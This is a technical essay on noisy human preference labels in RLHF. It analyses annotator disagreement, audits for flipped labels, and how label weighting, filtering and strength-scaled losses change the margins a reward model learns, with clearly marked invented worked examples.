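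Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) moved towards prescriptive annotation while building *HelpSteer2*. They report that κ for helpfulness scores was 0.465 at first. They then clarified edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five judgments per response. κ rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which large differences remained.

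Clearer guidelines probably account for some of this rise, but discarding dissenting judgments raises κ whether or not the dissenters were mistaken. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements came from subjectivity or individual preferences, and they and their contractor excluded about half of all judgments. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw annotations. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because they had the judgments the original release left out.

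### How much one label can reveal

Many developers have just one label per pair and might hope to find flipped labels by looking for those that contradict a reward model's prediction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), which proposes a weighted version of DPO, calculates the best that any such search could achieve.

Suppose the auditor knows the true reward margin d of a pair. The annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the label is then reversed with probability one half. If the label favours the response with the lower reward, the auditor's best guess is that it was reversed.

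That guess can go wrong in either case. If nothing reversed the label, it may still favour the lower-reward response because the annotator honestly chose it, which happens with probability 1 − σ(|d|). If something did reverse the label, it may favour the higher-reward response because the annotator had chosen the other one, which has the same probability. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

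1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Real flip rates are usually well below one half. The last column of the table gives the probability that a label favoring the lower-reward response is a flip, calculated with Bayes' rule and an assumed flip rate of 10%. At a margin of zero, this probability applies to a label favoring either response.

| True margin, ignoring sign | Lowest error if a flip is as likely as not | Chance that a contradicting label is a flip, at a 10% flip rate |
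|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

At a 10% flip rate, a contradicting label is more likely to be honest than flipped when the margin is below about 2.2. An auditor trying to minimize mistakes would therefore flag nothing in that range, even if they knew the rewards exactly.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. When |d| is large, the chance of an error on one pair is close to e^(−|d|), so a dataset of n pairs with that margin would produce about n·e^(−|d|) errors. This is below one only when |d| exceeds log n, the natural logarithm of n. Luo and colleagues prove that if every margin is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε > 0, the chance of identifying all the flips approaches 1 as the dataset grows. If a fixed share of pairs have margins below some constant, and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped,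 that chance approaches zero for every method.

For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2. At that margin, annotators would choose the better response 99.99% of the time, and few real pairs are so one-sided. The theorem doesn't rule out all label cleaning, because training can improve even if some flipped labels remain. But even a modest clean-up can't identify flipped labels when two responses are about equally good, because an honest annotator might choose either one. Collecting more pairs with one label each doesn't help, because each new pair has the same problem.

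In practice the auditor doesn't know d either and has to estimate it with a model trained on the same labels. If that model has learned a mistake the annotators share, such as taking length for quality, the correct labels will look suspicious. Luo and colleagues give an example in which a minority of flipped labels tied to response features pulls the initial model towards the wrong preference, and their method then stays near it.

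Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied this problem in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots that learn to move from preferences between pairs of movements. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to features such as how similar the two movements were. In most settings, methods with no denoising step did better than a leading denoising method built for random flips. The exceptions included a walking task in which flips that depended on the force in the robot's joints were easier to detect than random ones. To choose a method, a developer therefore needs to know which kinds of pairs have flipped labels, as well as the overall flip rate.

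### Carrying out an audit

The auditor should draw pairs at random from the whole dataset, including pairs with no recorded disagreement. New annotators then judge each pair without seeing the original label. Half of the annotators should see the two responses in the opposite order, so that a habit of choosing the first response doesn't look like a preference.

Two or three new labels per pair are too few to show why annotators disagree. If opinion is evenly split, three annotators will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, and five will all agree one time in 16. Even with five labels, a four-to-one vote is hard to interpret, because the dissenter may have made a mistake or may belong to a real minority.

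Tie options and ratings of preference strength can help explain why annotators disagree. Without a tie option, indifference looks like disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strength is informative on a related dataset, HelpSteer3. It withheld one annotator's judgment at a time and, where all the others preferred the same response, checked whether the withheld annotator agreed. They agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak on average, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong. The test left out cases where the remaining annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about contested pairs. It also doesn't establish whether a strong preference means a large gap in quality or just a pair that is easy to judge.

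The auditor should also ask annotators for a short reason for their choices, and ask some of them to judge the same pairs again a week or two later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record a weak, context-dependent preference or no preference at all. If annotators change their choices the second time, the pair is probably a near-tie, but if they disagree with each other and repeat their original choices, it is probably contested.

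Annotators' reasons can separate errors from minority opinions. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used them this way for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. They then saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. In a preference audit, other annotators might accept the reason "it's shorter, and I only wanted a quick answer" even if they would choose the longer response. They would probably reject the reason "it says that silver never needs polishing" once someone pointed out the mistake.

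Next, the auditor compares annotators. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) evaluates six statistical models for analysing repeated labels, covering each annotator's accuracy and biases and the difficulty of each item. Such models can identify people who answer at random. But they are designed to infer one correct label per item, so they may rate someone with unusual tastes as inaccurate on contested pairs. Recording when each judgment took place is also useful, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work systematically distort the labels.

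Errors that annotators share are the hardest to find, because they don't cause disagreement. If everyone prefers the longer response, or a false one that sounds more confident, κ is perfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends length-controlled evaluation for the preference for longer responses, and fact-checking or expert labels for the preference for confident false ones. In MultiPref, two of the four annotators for each pair have a graduate degree in a relevant field and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers, so expert and crowdworker labels can be compared.

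One way to test whether annotators favor longer responses is to pad a response with words that add no information and see whether the labels change. Correlations are easier to compute but give a rougher indication. The correlation between ratings of verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. A preference for longer answers may be only a matter of taste, but it becomes an error when annotators choose a longer answer that the guidelines would count as worse.

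### An example with invented counts

Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs with one label each, and guidelines that put accuracy first but don't mention length. Auditors draw 400 of the pairs, and five new annotators judge each one. The annotators can declare a tie but must also say which response they lean towards, so every pair has a majority. An expert checks the facts. All the numbers are invented.

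| Finding | Pairs | Original label opposes the new majority | Original label is a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: at least four of five agree, for a reason in the guidelines | 236 | 14 | 14 |
| Near-tie: mostly ties and slight preferences, or choices that change on repetition | 84 | 40 | unknown |
| Contested: strong and stable preferences on both sides | 56 | 25 | unknown |
| Shared error: the majority prefers a response that the expert finds to be false | 24 | 5 | 19 |
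| Total | 400 | 84 | at least 33 |

The original labels oppose the new majority on 84 pairs, or 21%. Only 14 of those labels are known flips, while 65 belong to near-ties and contested pairs and 5 are correct labels on pairs the majority got wrong, so 21% is not the noise rate. The other 19 of the 33 known flips agree with the majority. Giving zero weight to every label that opposes the majority would therefore discard 70 labels without a known error and keep more than half of the known flips.

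The known flips make up about 8% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11%, but they aren't evenly spread. Suppose 100 of the 400 pairs have one response at least twice as long as the other, and 21 of the 33 flips are among them. The flip rate is then 21% for those pairs and 4% for the rest. A correction that assumed 8% everywhere would correct too little where annotators were choosing long, false answers and too much elsewhere.

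## What a weight does to the learned reward

After an audit, a developer choosing weights still needs to know how a given weight changes the learned reward. For a single pair, a short formula describes this change, which depends on whether labels for A and labels for B carry the same weight.

### The best margin for one pair

Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share q of them mark A. Each label for A has weight g⁺ and each label for B has weight g⁻. Let m be A's reward minus B's, whichever response the annotator marked. A label for A then has loss −log σ(m), a label for B has loss −log σ(−m), and the average weighted loss is

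L(m) = −q g⁺ log σ(m) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−m)

Labels for A push the margin up and labels for B push it down. The loss is lowest where the two pushes cancel:

q g⁺ (1 − σ(m)) = (1 − q) g⁻ σ(m)

Rearranging gives the odds σ(m) / (1 − σ(m)), whose logarithm is m itself. The best margin is therefore

m* = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive this for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, as groundwork for PACMR-DPO, which learns its weights during training. The algebra is the same for a separate reward model.

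The first term is the log-odds of the labels, which is what unweighted training learns, and the second is the effect of the weights. Doubling the weight of labels for A relative to labels for B adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin for any value of q, while doubling both weights leaves the margin unchanged.

The formula assumes that the model can set this pair's margin freely and that the pair has many labels. When each pair has only one label, q is in effect the share among pairs that the model treats as alike, such as all pairs of a short, correct response and a long, wrong one.

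### Restoring a preference and exaggerating one

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and 20% of labels flip at random. Of every 100 labels, 64 are unflipped labels for A and 4 are labels flipped from B to A, so the dataset has a 68/32 split. The model learns a margin of 0.75 when the true one is 1.39. The true odds are 4 to 1 and the recorded odds are 2.125 to 1, so weighting labels for A 4 / 2.125 = 1.88 times as heavily as labels for B restores the 80/20 preference.

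Weighting each label by the probability that it is honest produces exactly this ratio. Of the 68 labels for A, 64 are honest, so each gets a weight of 0.94. Of the 32 labels for B, only 16 are honest, so each gets 0.5. But these probabilities depend on the true 80/20 preference, which the developer is trying to learn.

The ratio also differs from pair to pair, even with the same 20% flip rate everywhere:

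| True preference for A | True margin | Recorded share for A | Margin learned without weights | Weight ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 | 5.68 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 25.7 |

Random flips compress the learned margins, and at this flip rate no learned margin can exceed log 4, or about 1.39. The compression is greatest for the most one-sided pairs. An exact tie needs no correction, because random flips leave evenly split labels evenly split. A rule that reduces weights near a margin of zero therefore acts where random flips distort the learned reward least.

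Flips that favour one kind of response are more dangerous. Suppose A is short and correct, B is long and wrong, and 80% of people would choose A if they checked the facts. If 40% of the labels that should favour A are flipped to B, and only 5% are flipped the other way, the recorded share for A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%. The clear preference for A now looks like a near-tie that slightly favours B. To restore it, labels for A would need about 4.2 times the weight of labels for B, which a developer could not work out from the labels alone.

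The same arithmetic does harm on a contested pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer about necklaces, 40% prefer the short one, and every label accurately records the annotator's preference. If a weighting rule halves the weight of labels that disagree with the majority, the effective counts per 100 labels are 60 and 20, so the model learns a 75/25 preference instead of 60/40.

This exaggeration carries over to the language model. Rearranging the formula for DPO's implicit reward shows that the ideal language model multiplies its original odds of giving A over B by e^(m/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With β = 0.5, a 60/40 preference multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a 75/25 preference multiplies them by 9. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model would give the long one 90% of the time instead of 69%.

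A recorded 60/40 split could also come from a true 75/25 preference with 30% of labels flipped at random, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Halving the minority's weight would then recover the true preference. The two situations produce identical labels but require different weights, and the developer can distinguish them only through an audit.

### Weights that ignore the label

A label-independent weight has g⁺ = g⁻, so the second term of the formula is log 1, which is zero. The best margin is the same with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 10. If w is the common weight, the average push on the margin is

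w(q − σ(m))

The weight changes how fast the margin moves, but the margin's final value depends only on the labels. So in a model flexible enough to fit each kind of pair separately, a label-independent weight can slow the model's approach to the wrong answer but can't correct for flipped labels, however well the developer chooses it.

Such weights do change the result when the model has to give different kinds of pairs the same margin. Suppose a small reward model can detect only which response is longer. In the training data, the longer response wins 70% of the time on creative-writing prompts and 40% on maths prompts, and there are equally many of each. The model's best prediction is the weighted average of these rates. With equal weights that is 55%, so the model favours longer responses on all prompts. With triple weight on maths it is (70 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 47.5%, so the model favours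 shorter ones. A larger model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would learn 70% and 40% under either weighting.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, illustrate the effect of weights with the textbook example of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line can't match the curve everywhere, and the weights determine where the errors fall.

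Sharing also lets label-independent weights reduce the effect of flips indirectly. Suppose two equally large groups of pairs have the same true 80/20 preference, but 20% of the labels in one group are flipped and none in the other. A model that treats the groups alike learns a 74% preference. If the developer cuts the noisy group's weight to a quarter, the model learns 77.6%. The lower weight makes the model rely more on clean pairs that resemble the noisy ones, without correcting any labels. This works only if such clean pairs exist and an audit has shown where the flips are concentrated.

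Even a very large reward model can't set every margin independently, because it gives each response one reward and its margins have to add up. If the margin between A and B is 1.39 and so is the margin between B and C, the margin between A and C must be 2.77. With 20% random flips, the labels imply margins of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18, which no three rewards can produce. The weights would then determine which pair the model fits most closely. This conflict only arises directly where the same responses appear in several pairs.

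### What near-ties teach

In classification with one true label per example, a split vote is a sign of error, but under the Bradley–Terry model it measures the margin between two rewards. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, the margin is 1, and if half of them do, it is zero. The model needs the minority's labels to learn the size of the margin, because without them the data would give only an order, which is compatible with a margin of 0.1 or 100.

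How much one label teaches depends on more than the margin, though. Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that it adds up a response's features, each multiplied by a coefficient that the model has to learn. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features and p the probability of choosing A. Statisticians measure what a label reveals about the coefficients by the Fisher information, which is the expected curvature of the loss. For a single feature it is

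p(1 − p)x²

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). The margin changes by x for each unit change in the coefficient, so the second derivative with respect to the coefficient is p(1 − p)x². With several features, x² becomes a matrix whose diagonal entries sum to the squared length of the feature difference. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this result to choose pairs for annotation and concludes that a good comparison needs both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome.

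In the following invented example, the reward is accuracy plus brevity, and each unit of either is worth one point.

| Pair | Accuracy, A minus B | Brevity, A minus B | Margin | p(1 − p) | Squared difference | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical responses | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A more accurate, B shorter | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 | 18 | 4.5 |
| A better on both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 18 | 0.04 |

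The first two pairs have the same margin, but a label on the second is 900 times as informative. It is also about 100 times as informative as a label on the clear-cut pair, whose outcome is almost certain beforehand. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes the limiting case, in which comparing an alternative with itself yields no information. A rule that lowers weights near a margin of zero would therefore gain little from down-weighting the first pair and lose a great deal of information by down-weighting the second.

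The balanced pair shows how much accuracy is worth relative to brevity, but not the overall scale of the reward, because multiplying both coefficients by ten would leave its margin at zero. Estimating the scale requires pairs on which people usually but not always agree. When the responses differ on a single feature, a pair gives the most information about the scale at a margin of about 2.4, where roughly 92% of people choose the better response.

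This is not a reason to give informative pairs extra weight, because if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the unweighted loss already uses each label efficiently in large samples. The calculation also treats the features as fixed, but a neural network learns them too, partly from labels on near-identical pairs such as the two programs that differ by one bug.

### Keeping only the clear-cut pairs

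Developers sometimes respond to disagreement by keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree, which changes the scale of the learned reward. Suppose five annotators judge each pair and the developer records each unanimous vote as a single label. On a pair with a true 80/20 preference, all five choose A with probability 0.8⁵ and all five choose B with probability 0.2⁵, so the odds for A among unanimous votes are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The margin, which is the log of the odds, rises from 1.39 to 6.93. A 60/40 preference becomes 88/12. Every margin is multiplied by five, so the order of the responses stays the same.

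If a stricter filter leaves only labels that agree with each other for each kind of pair, q is 1 and log(q / (1 − q)) is infinite, so there is no longer a limit. Doubling any set of rewards that ranks all the remaining pairs correctly doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite set of rewards is best.

Once the margin m is large, the gradient factor 1 − σ(m) is close to e^(−m), so with a constant step size the margin grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Its value when training stops therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one response over the other.

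Weights that depend on the model's own predictions can make its margins grow faster. Luo and colleagues observe that margins grow during DPO training, and that down-weighting the labels that disagree with the model's predictions makes them larger still when the model is trained again. A fixed threshold on the margins then marks a growing share of labels as suspicious.

Extreme margins also make the model's other predictions unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study three options, here called A, B and C, where people choose B over C 98% of the time. If they choose A over C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between A and B. If they choose A over C 99.99% of the time, an increase of about two percentage points, it predicts that 99.5% prefer A to B. (The paper prints 96%,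 but its formula gives 99.5%.)

It would take many comparisons with C to tell these two cases apart. In 100 comparisons of A with C, an annotator would choose C about twice in the first case and almost never in the second. Ten direct comparisons of A with B would usually be enough, because the votes would be mixed in the first case and nearly unanimous in the second. If the developer has thrown out the pairs that split annotators, those direct comparisons will be missing.

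### A third of the labels on the wrong side

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report a large simulation that offers some evidence on what happens when a developer leaves split labels as they are and collects more of them. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", rewards. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs. In one version of the data, the label always went to the response with the higher gold reward. In the other, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the first version.

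They then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, with the ordinary unweighted loss and a single pass through the data. To test each reward model, they used it to pick the best of N responses to new prompts, for values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward its picks reached at any N.

With both noiseless and random labels, this peak kept rising with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with random ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the same growth is achievable with Bradley–Terry labels, though their theory predicts that it needs more comparisons. They suggest the extra comparisons let the noise average out.

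These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward. The gain also grows slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 would add about 3%.

A third of the labels favoured the worse response, but none of them was a flip. They all came from the process that the unweighted loss assumes, so a weight had nothing to correct. Extra data doesn't average out flips. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true 80/20 preference appears as 68/32, and more labels only bring the model's estimate closer to 68/32. These random flips preserve the order of the two responses, but flips that favour long answers can reverse it, and more data then reinforces the reversal.

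### Do weights act at all in large networks?

The formula for the best margin describes where training ends up if a pair, or a group of similar pairs, has conflicting labels. A large network can instead memorise each training pair individually. Each pair then has a single label, so q is 0 or 1, the first term of the formula is infinite, and adding log(g⁺ / g⁻) doesn't change the best margin.

Byrd and Lipton tested this prediction on image and text classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. For each of the 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine runs. On average, 82% of these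 votes agreed on a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

Flipping 5% of the labels didn't restore the effect of the sample weights, because the network could still fit every training example, even the mislabelled ones. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This makes sense because only the L2 penalty stops the margins from growing. But it is awkward for the developer, because the strength of an unrelated penalty now determines how much the sample weights count.

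Removing examples did have a lasting effect in the same experiments. This suggests that, for preference data, a weight of zero has a different kind of effect from a small positive weight. A network that trains for long enough may memorise a flipped pair with a weight of 0.01, but it can't memorise a pair that is left out of training.

Later theory explains why the effect of the weights fades. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, whatever positive weights it uses. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. Training tends to be faster when examples close to the boundary have larger weights, whereas the remedy for noisy labels gives those examples smaller weights. When no boundary can separate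 some of the data, the weights permanently affect the solution for that part. Random disagreement among similar preference pairs makes them impossible to separate, as long as the model doesn't memorise them.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. At large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by w gives e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 8 is therefore equivalent to shifting the margin by about 2.1, which is large relative to a margin of 3 but negligible relative to 100. They proposed losses that fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^α with α positive. A weight then rescales the margin by a constant factor, and its effect lasts however long training continues. In their tests on image data with imbalanced groups, this raised accuracy by up to 9% over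 weighted cross-entropy. The drawback for a reward model is that the best margin under such a loss is no longer the log-odds of people's choices.

### What a single pass implies

Reward-model training is usually much shorter than the training in these experiments. Aouad and colleagues used 500 updates on their largest dataset, with batches of 600 comparisons. The cat-and-dog network was trained with about 625,000 updates, in batches of 16 images. In Byrd and Lipton's text experiment, the language model BERT needed more than 100 passes over the data before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes. Training a reward model for a single pass therefore probably ends while the weights still affect its predictions.

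Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined that early phase. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Under the ordinary loss, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of this setup, both losses lead to the same end point, but the common distinctions emerge first under the ordinary loss. A reward model may likewise learn broad, frequent patterns, such as a preference for tidy formatting, well before it learns to spot a rare kind of factual error. A larger weight on examples of that error could then help, even if longer training would have made the weight irrelevant.

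Short training also makes the size of the effect harder to predict. The ratio of 1.88 restores an 80/20 preference only if training runs long enough for the margin to reach its best value. After one pass the margin may not have reached it, and a label-independent weight can change how far the margin has moved, even though it would have no effect at convergence. The learning rate and the number of similar pairs matter as much as the weight.

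The right ratio can also depend on the size of the model, according to results on training only a network's last layer. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculated the weight on the rarer of two classes that gives both the same error rate. With unlimited data, this weight is the ratio of the class sizes, so a class that makes up 20% of the examples needs a weight of 4. If the layer has one input feature for every five examples, as with 4,096 features and about 20,000 examples, their formula raises that weight to 7. If there are 40% as many features as examples, no finite weight equalises the errors. These results assume a squared loss and bell-shaped data, and they concern class imbalance, so the numbers don't transfer to flipped labels. The results still suggest treating a ratio such as 1.88 as a starting point for experiments.

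There is little direct evidence on how weighting affects large language models. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, wrote that its behaviour in such models was not yet understood. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that, in four open-weight language models, rewriting the responses in influential training examples had a stronger and longer-lasting effect on behaviour than changing the examples' weights. The experiments did not involve preference labels, and they concerned behaviours with a clear opposite response, such as declining to answer. Still, the results suggest that correcting a label is better than reducing its weight when the developer knows the correct label.

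A developer can check whether the weights' effect is fading during training by tracking how often the reward model agrees with its training labels. On pairs where 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a model that has learned only the general pattern can agree with at most about 80% of the labels. If agreement climbs towards 100%, the model is memorising the flipped labels and the weights are losing their effect.

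## Weights fixed before training: preference strength, score gaps and loss shape

A developer can choose a weighting rule before training without estimating which labels are wrong. The weights may come from annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response, or from the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. The developer can also change the shape of the loss so that a pair's weight depends on its margin during training. Most of these rules give weak preferences less influence.

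### Margin and scaled losses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared two ways of using strength ratings. Three to five annotators judged each pair and marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. These ratings give a strength s of 1, 2 or 3. If m is the margin in favour of the marked response, the losses are:

- Regular: −log σ(m)
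- Margin: −log σ(m − s)
- Scaled: −s · log σ(m)

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2 and trains the model toward a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which weights each pair by s, so a "much better" pair counts three times. The table gives some of their loss values, rounded, and the push each loss exerts on the margin.

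| Model's margin m | Strength s | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Push, margin loss | Push, scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the third row, the margin loss is high although the model ranks the pair correctly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that this could move the model away from correct predictions. But the gradient with respect to the score difference still favors the correct ranking, and it is about as large under the scaled loss. The two losses differ more in the last row, where the model ranks a strong preference wrongly. The scaled loss nearly triples the gradient there, while the margin loss can never produce a gradient larger than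 1.

The scaled loss and the margin loss also lead to different rewards. If 80% of people prefer A and every label has strength 3, the scaled loss still gives the correct margin of 1.39, because labels for and against A have the same weight. The margin loss gives 4.10, which would mean that 98% prefer A.

The scaled loss changes the learned preference when one side feels more strongly. If 60 of 100 people slightly prefer the long answer about necklaces (weight 1) and 40 find the short one much better (weight 3), the weighted totals are 60 and 120, so the model scores the short answer higher. A developer may want intensity to count, but the model then no longer predicts which answer most people choose.

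### Whether errors gather among slight preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is also more robust to annotation errors. They argue that people seldom choose the wrong response when the other is much better, so most errors fall on slight preferences, which have the lowest weight. They don't measure error rates by preference strength. The HelpSteer3 test that withheld one annotator at a time gives the idea some support, because all the dissent came from weak preferences, but it can't detect errors that annotators share.

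The following invented counts show how much depends on this. There are 1,000 labels, with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

| Rating | Labels | Flips, if slight preferences are least reliable | Flips, if strong preferences are least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 500 | 80 | 25 |
| Better | 300 | 18 | 30 |
| Much better | 200 | 4 | 40 |
| Flipped share of labels | | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| Flipped share of total weight | | 7.5% | 12.1% |

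The last column could describe annotators who confidently choose false answers. The scaled loss would then make the reward model worse.

Many slight preferences also aren't errors. In its guidelines, the project told annotators to use "slightly better" only for minor differences and matters of personal taste, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. A low weight on these labels therefore reduces the influence of near-ties and contested pairs as well as mistakes.

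### Results with strength ratings

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested the losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Starting model | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

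The scaled loss came first in both comparisons. In the first, it gained about three points each on safety and difficult chat prompts but lost two on reasoning. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates and up to four checkpoints per run, then reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score, so a lead of about one point could partly be luck.

The data was also unusually clean. The researchers removed 10% of the pairs because annotators disagreed widely about them, using a filter much like HelpSteer2's, and another 22% because their average rating rounded to zero. Most of the near-ties and contested pairs were therefore gone before any weight was applied. Putting the disputed 10% back lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, so this filtering mattered about as much as the weights. The three losses made little difference when the researchers adapted them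 to DPO. The resulting language models scored within 0.3 points of each other on Arena Hard, a test of chat responses, with a margin of error of nearly three points.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss because of this comparison. A later test, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), was less favourable. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench. On RewardBench the difference was as large as five points in either direction, depending on the model. Training ran for eight passes through the data, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found that more than one caused overfitting, so the weights may have lost some of their effect. The main comparison also had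 no unweighted loss, so it doesn't show whether either method was better than ordinary training.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose predicting the strength rating instead of using it as a weight. Their model learns cut-off points along the margin, so that a small margin predicts "slightly better" and a large one predicts "much better". If the model gives a "slightly better" pair a margin of 5, their loss pushes the margin down, while the scaled loss still pushes it up a little. A weak preference is then evidence that the two responses are close in quality. The best version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. In a separate comparison with the regular loss, it reduced RewardBench errors from 433 to 282.

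Strength ratings may be too noisy to help much. *ResponseRank* used them to rank pairs by strength, comparing only ratings from the same annotator because people use the scale differently. Over 30 training runs, this improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Ranking pairs by how much four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

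### The Preference Difference filter

Without strength ratings, a developer can weight each pair by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. Some projects drop pairs with small gaps or equal ratings. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), for example, excluded pairs with equal or nearly equal preferences because they could introduce ambiguity.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They train an initial reward model on all the data, calculate the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and train a new model on the pairs with the largest differences.

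Their argument concerns the error from having only one label. Let p be the share of people who prefer the marked response. With many annotators, the average loss on a pair would be −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), but with one label it is −log σ(m). The two differ by (1 − p)m. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and write the result as

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(m²)

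where E is the average and Var the variance. The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, hence the "high and consistent" of the title. They assume that each label is a single draw from the Bradley–Terry model and that p is at least one half. These assumptions conflict, because single draws sometimes favour the less popular response.

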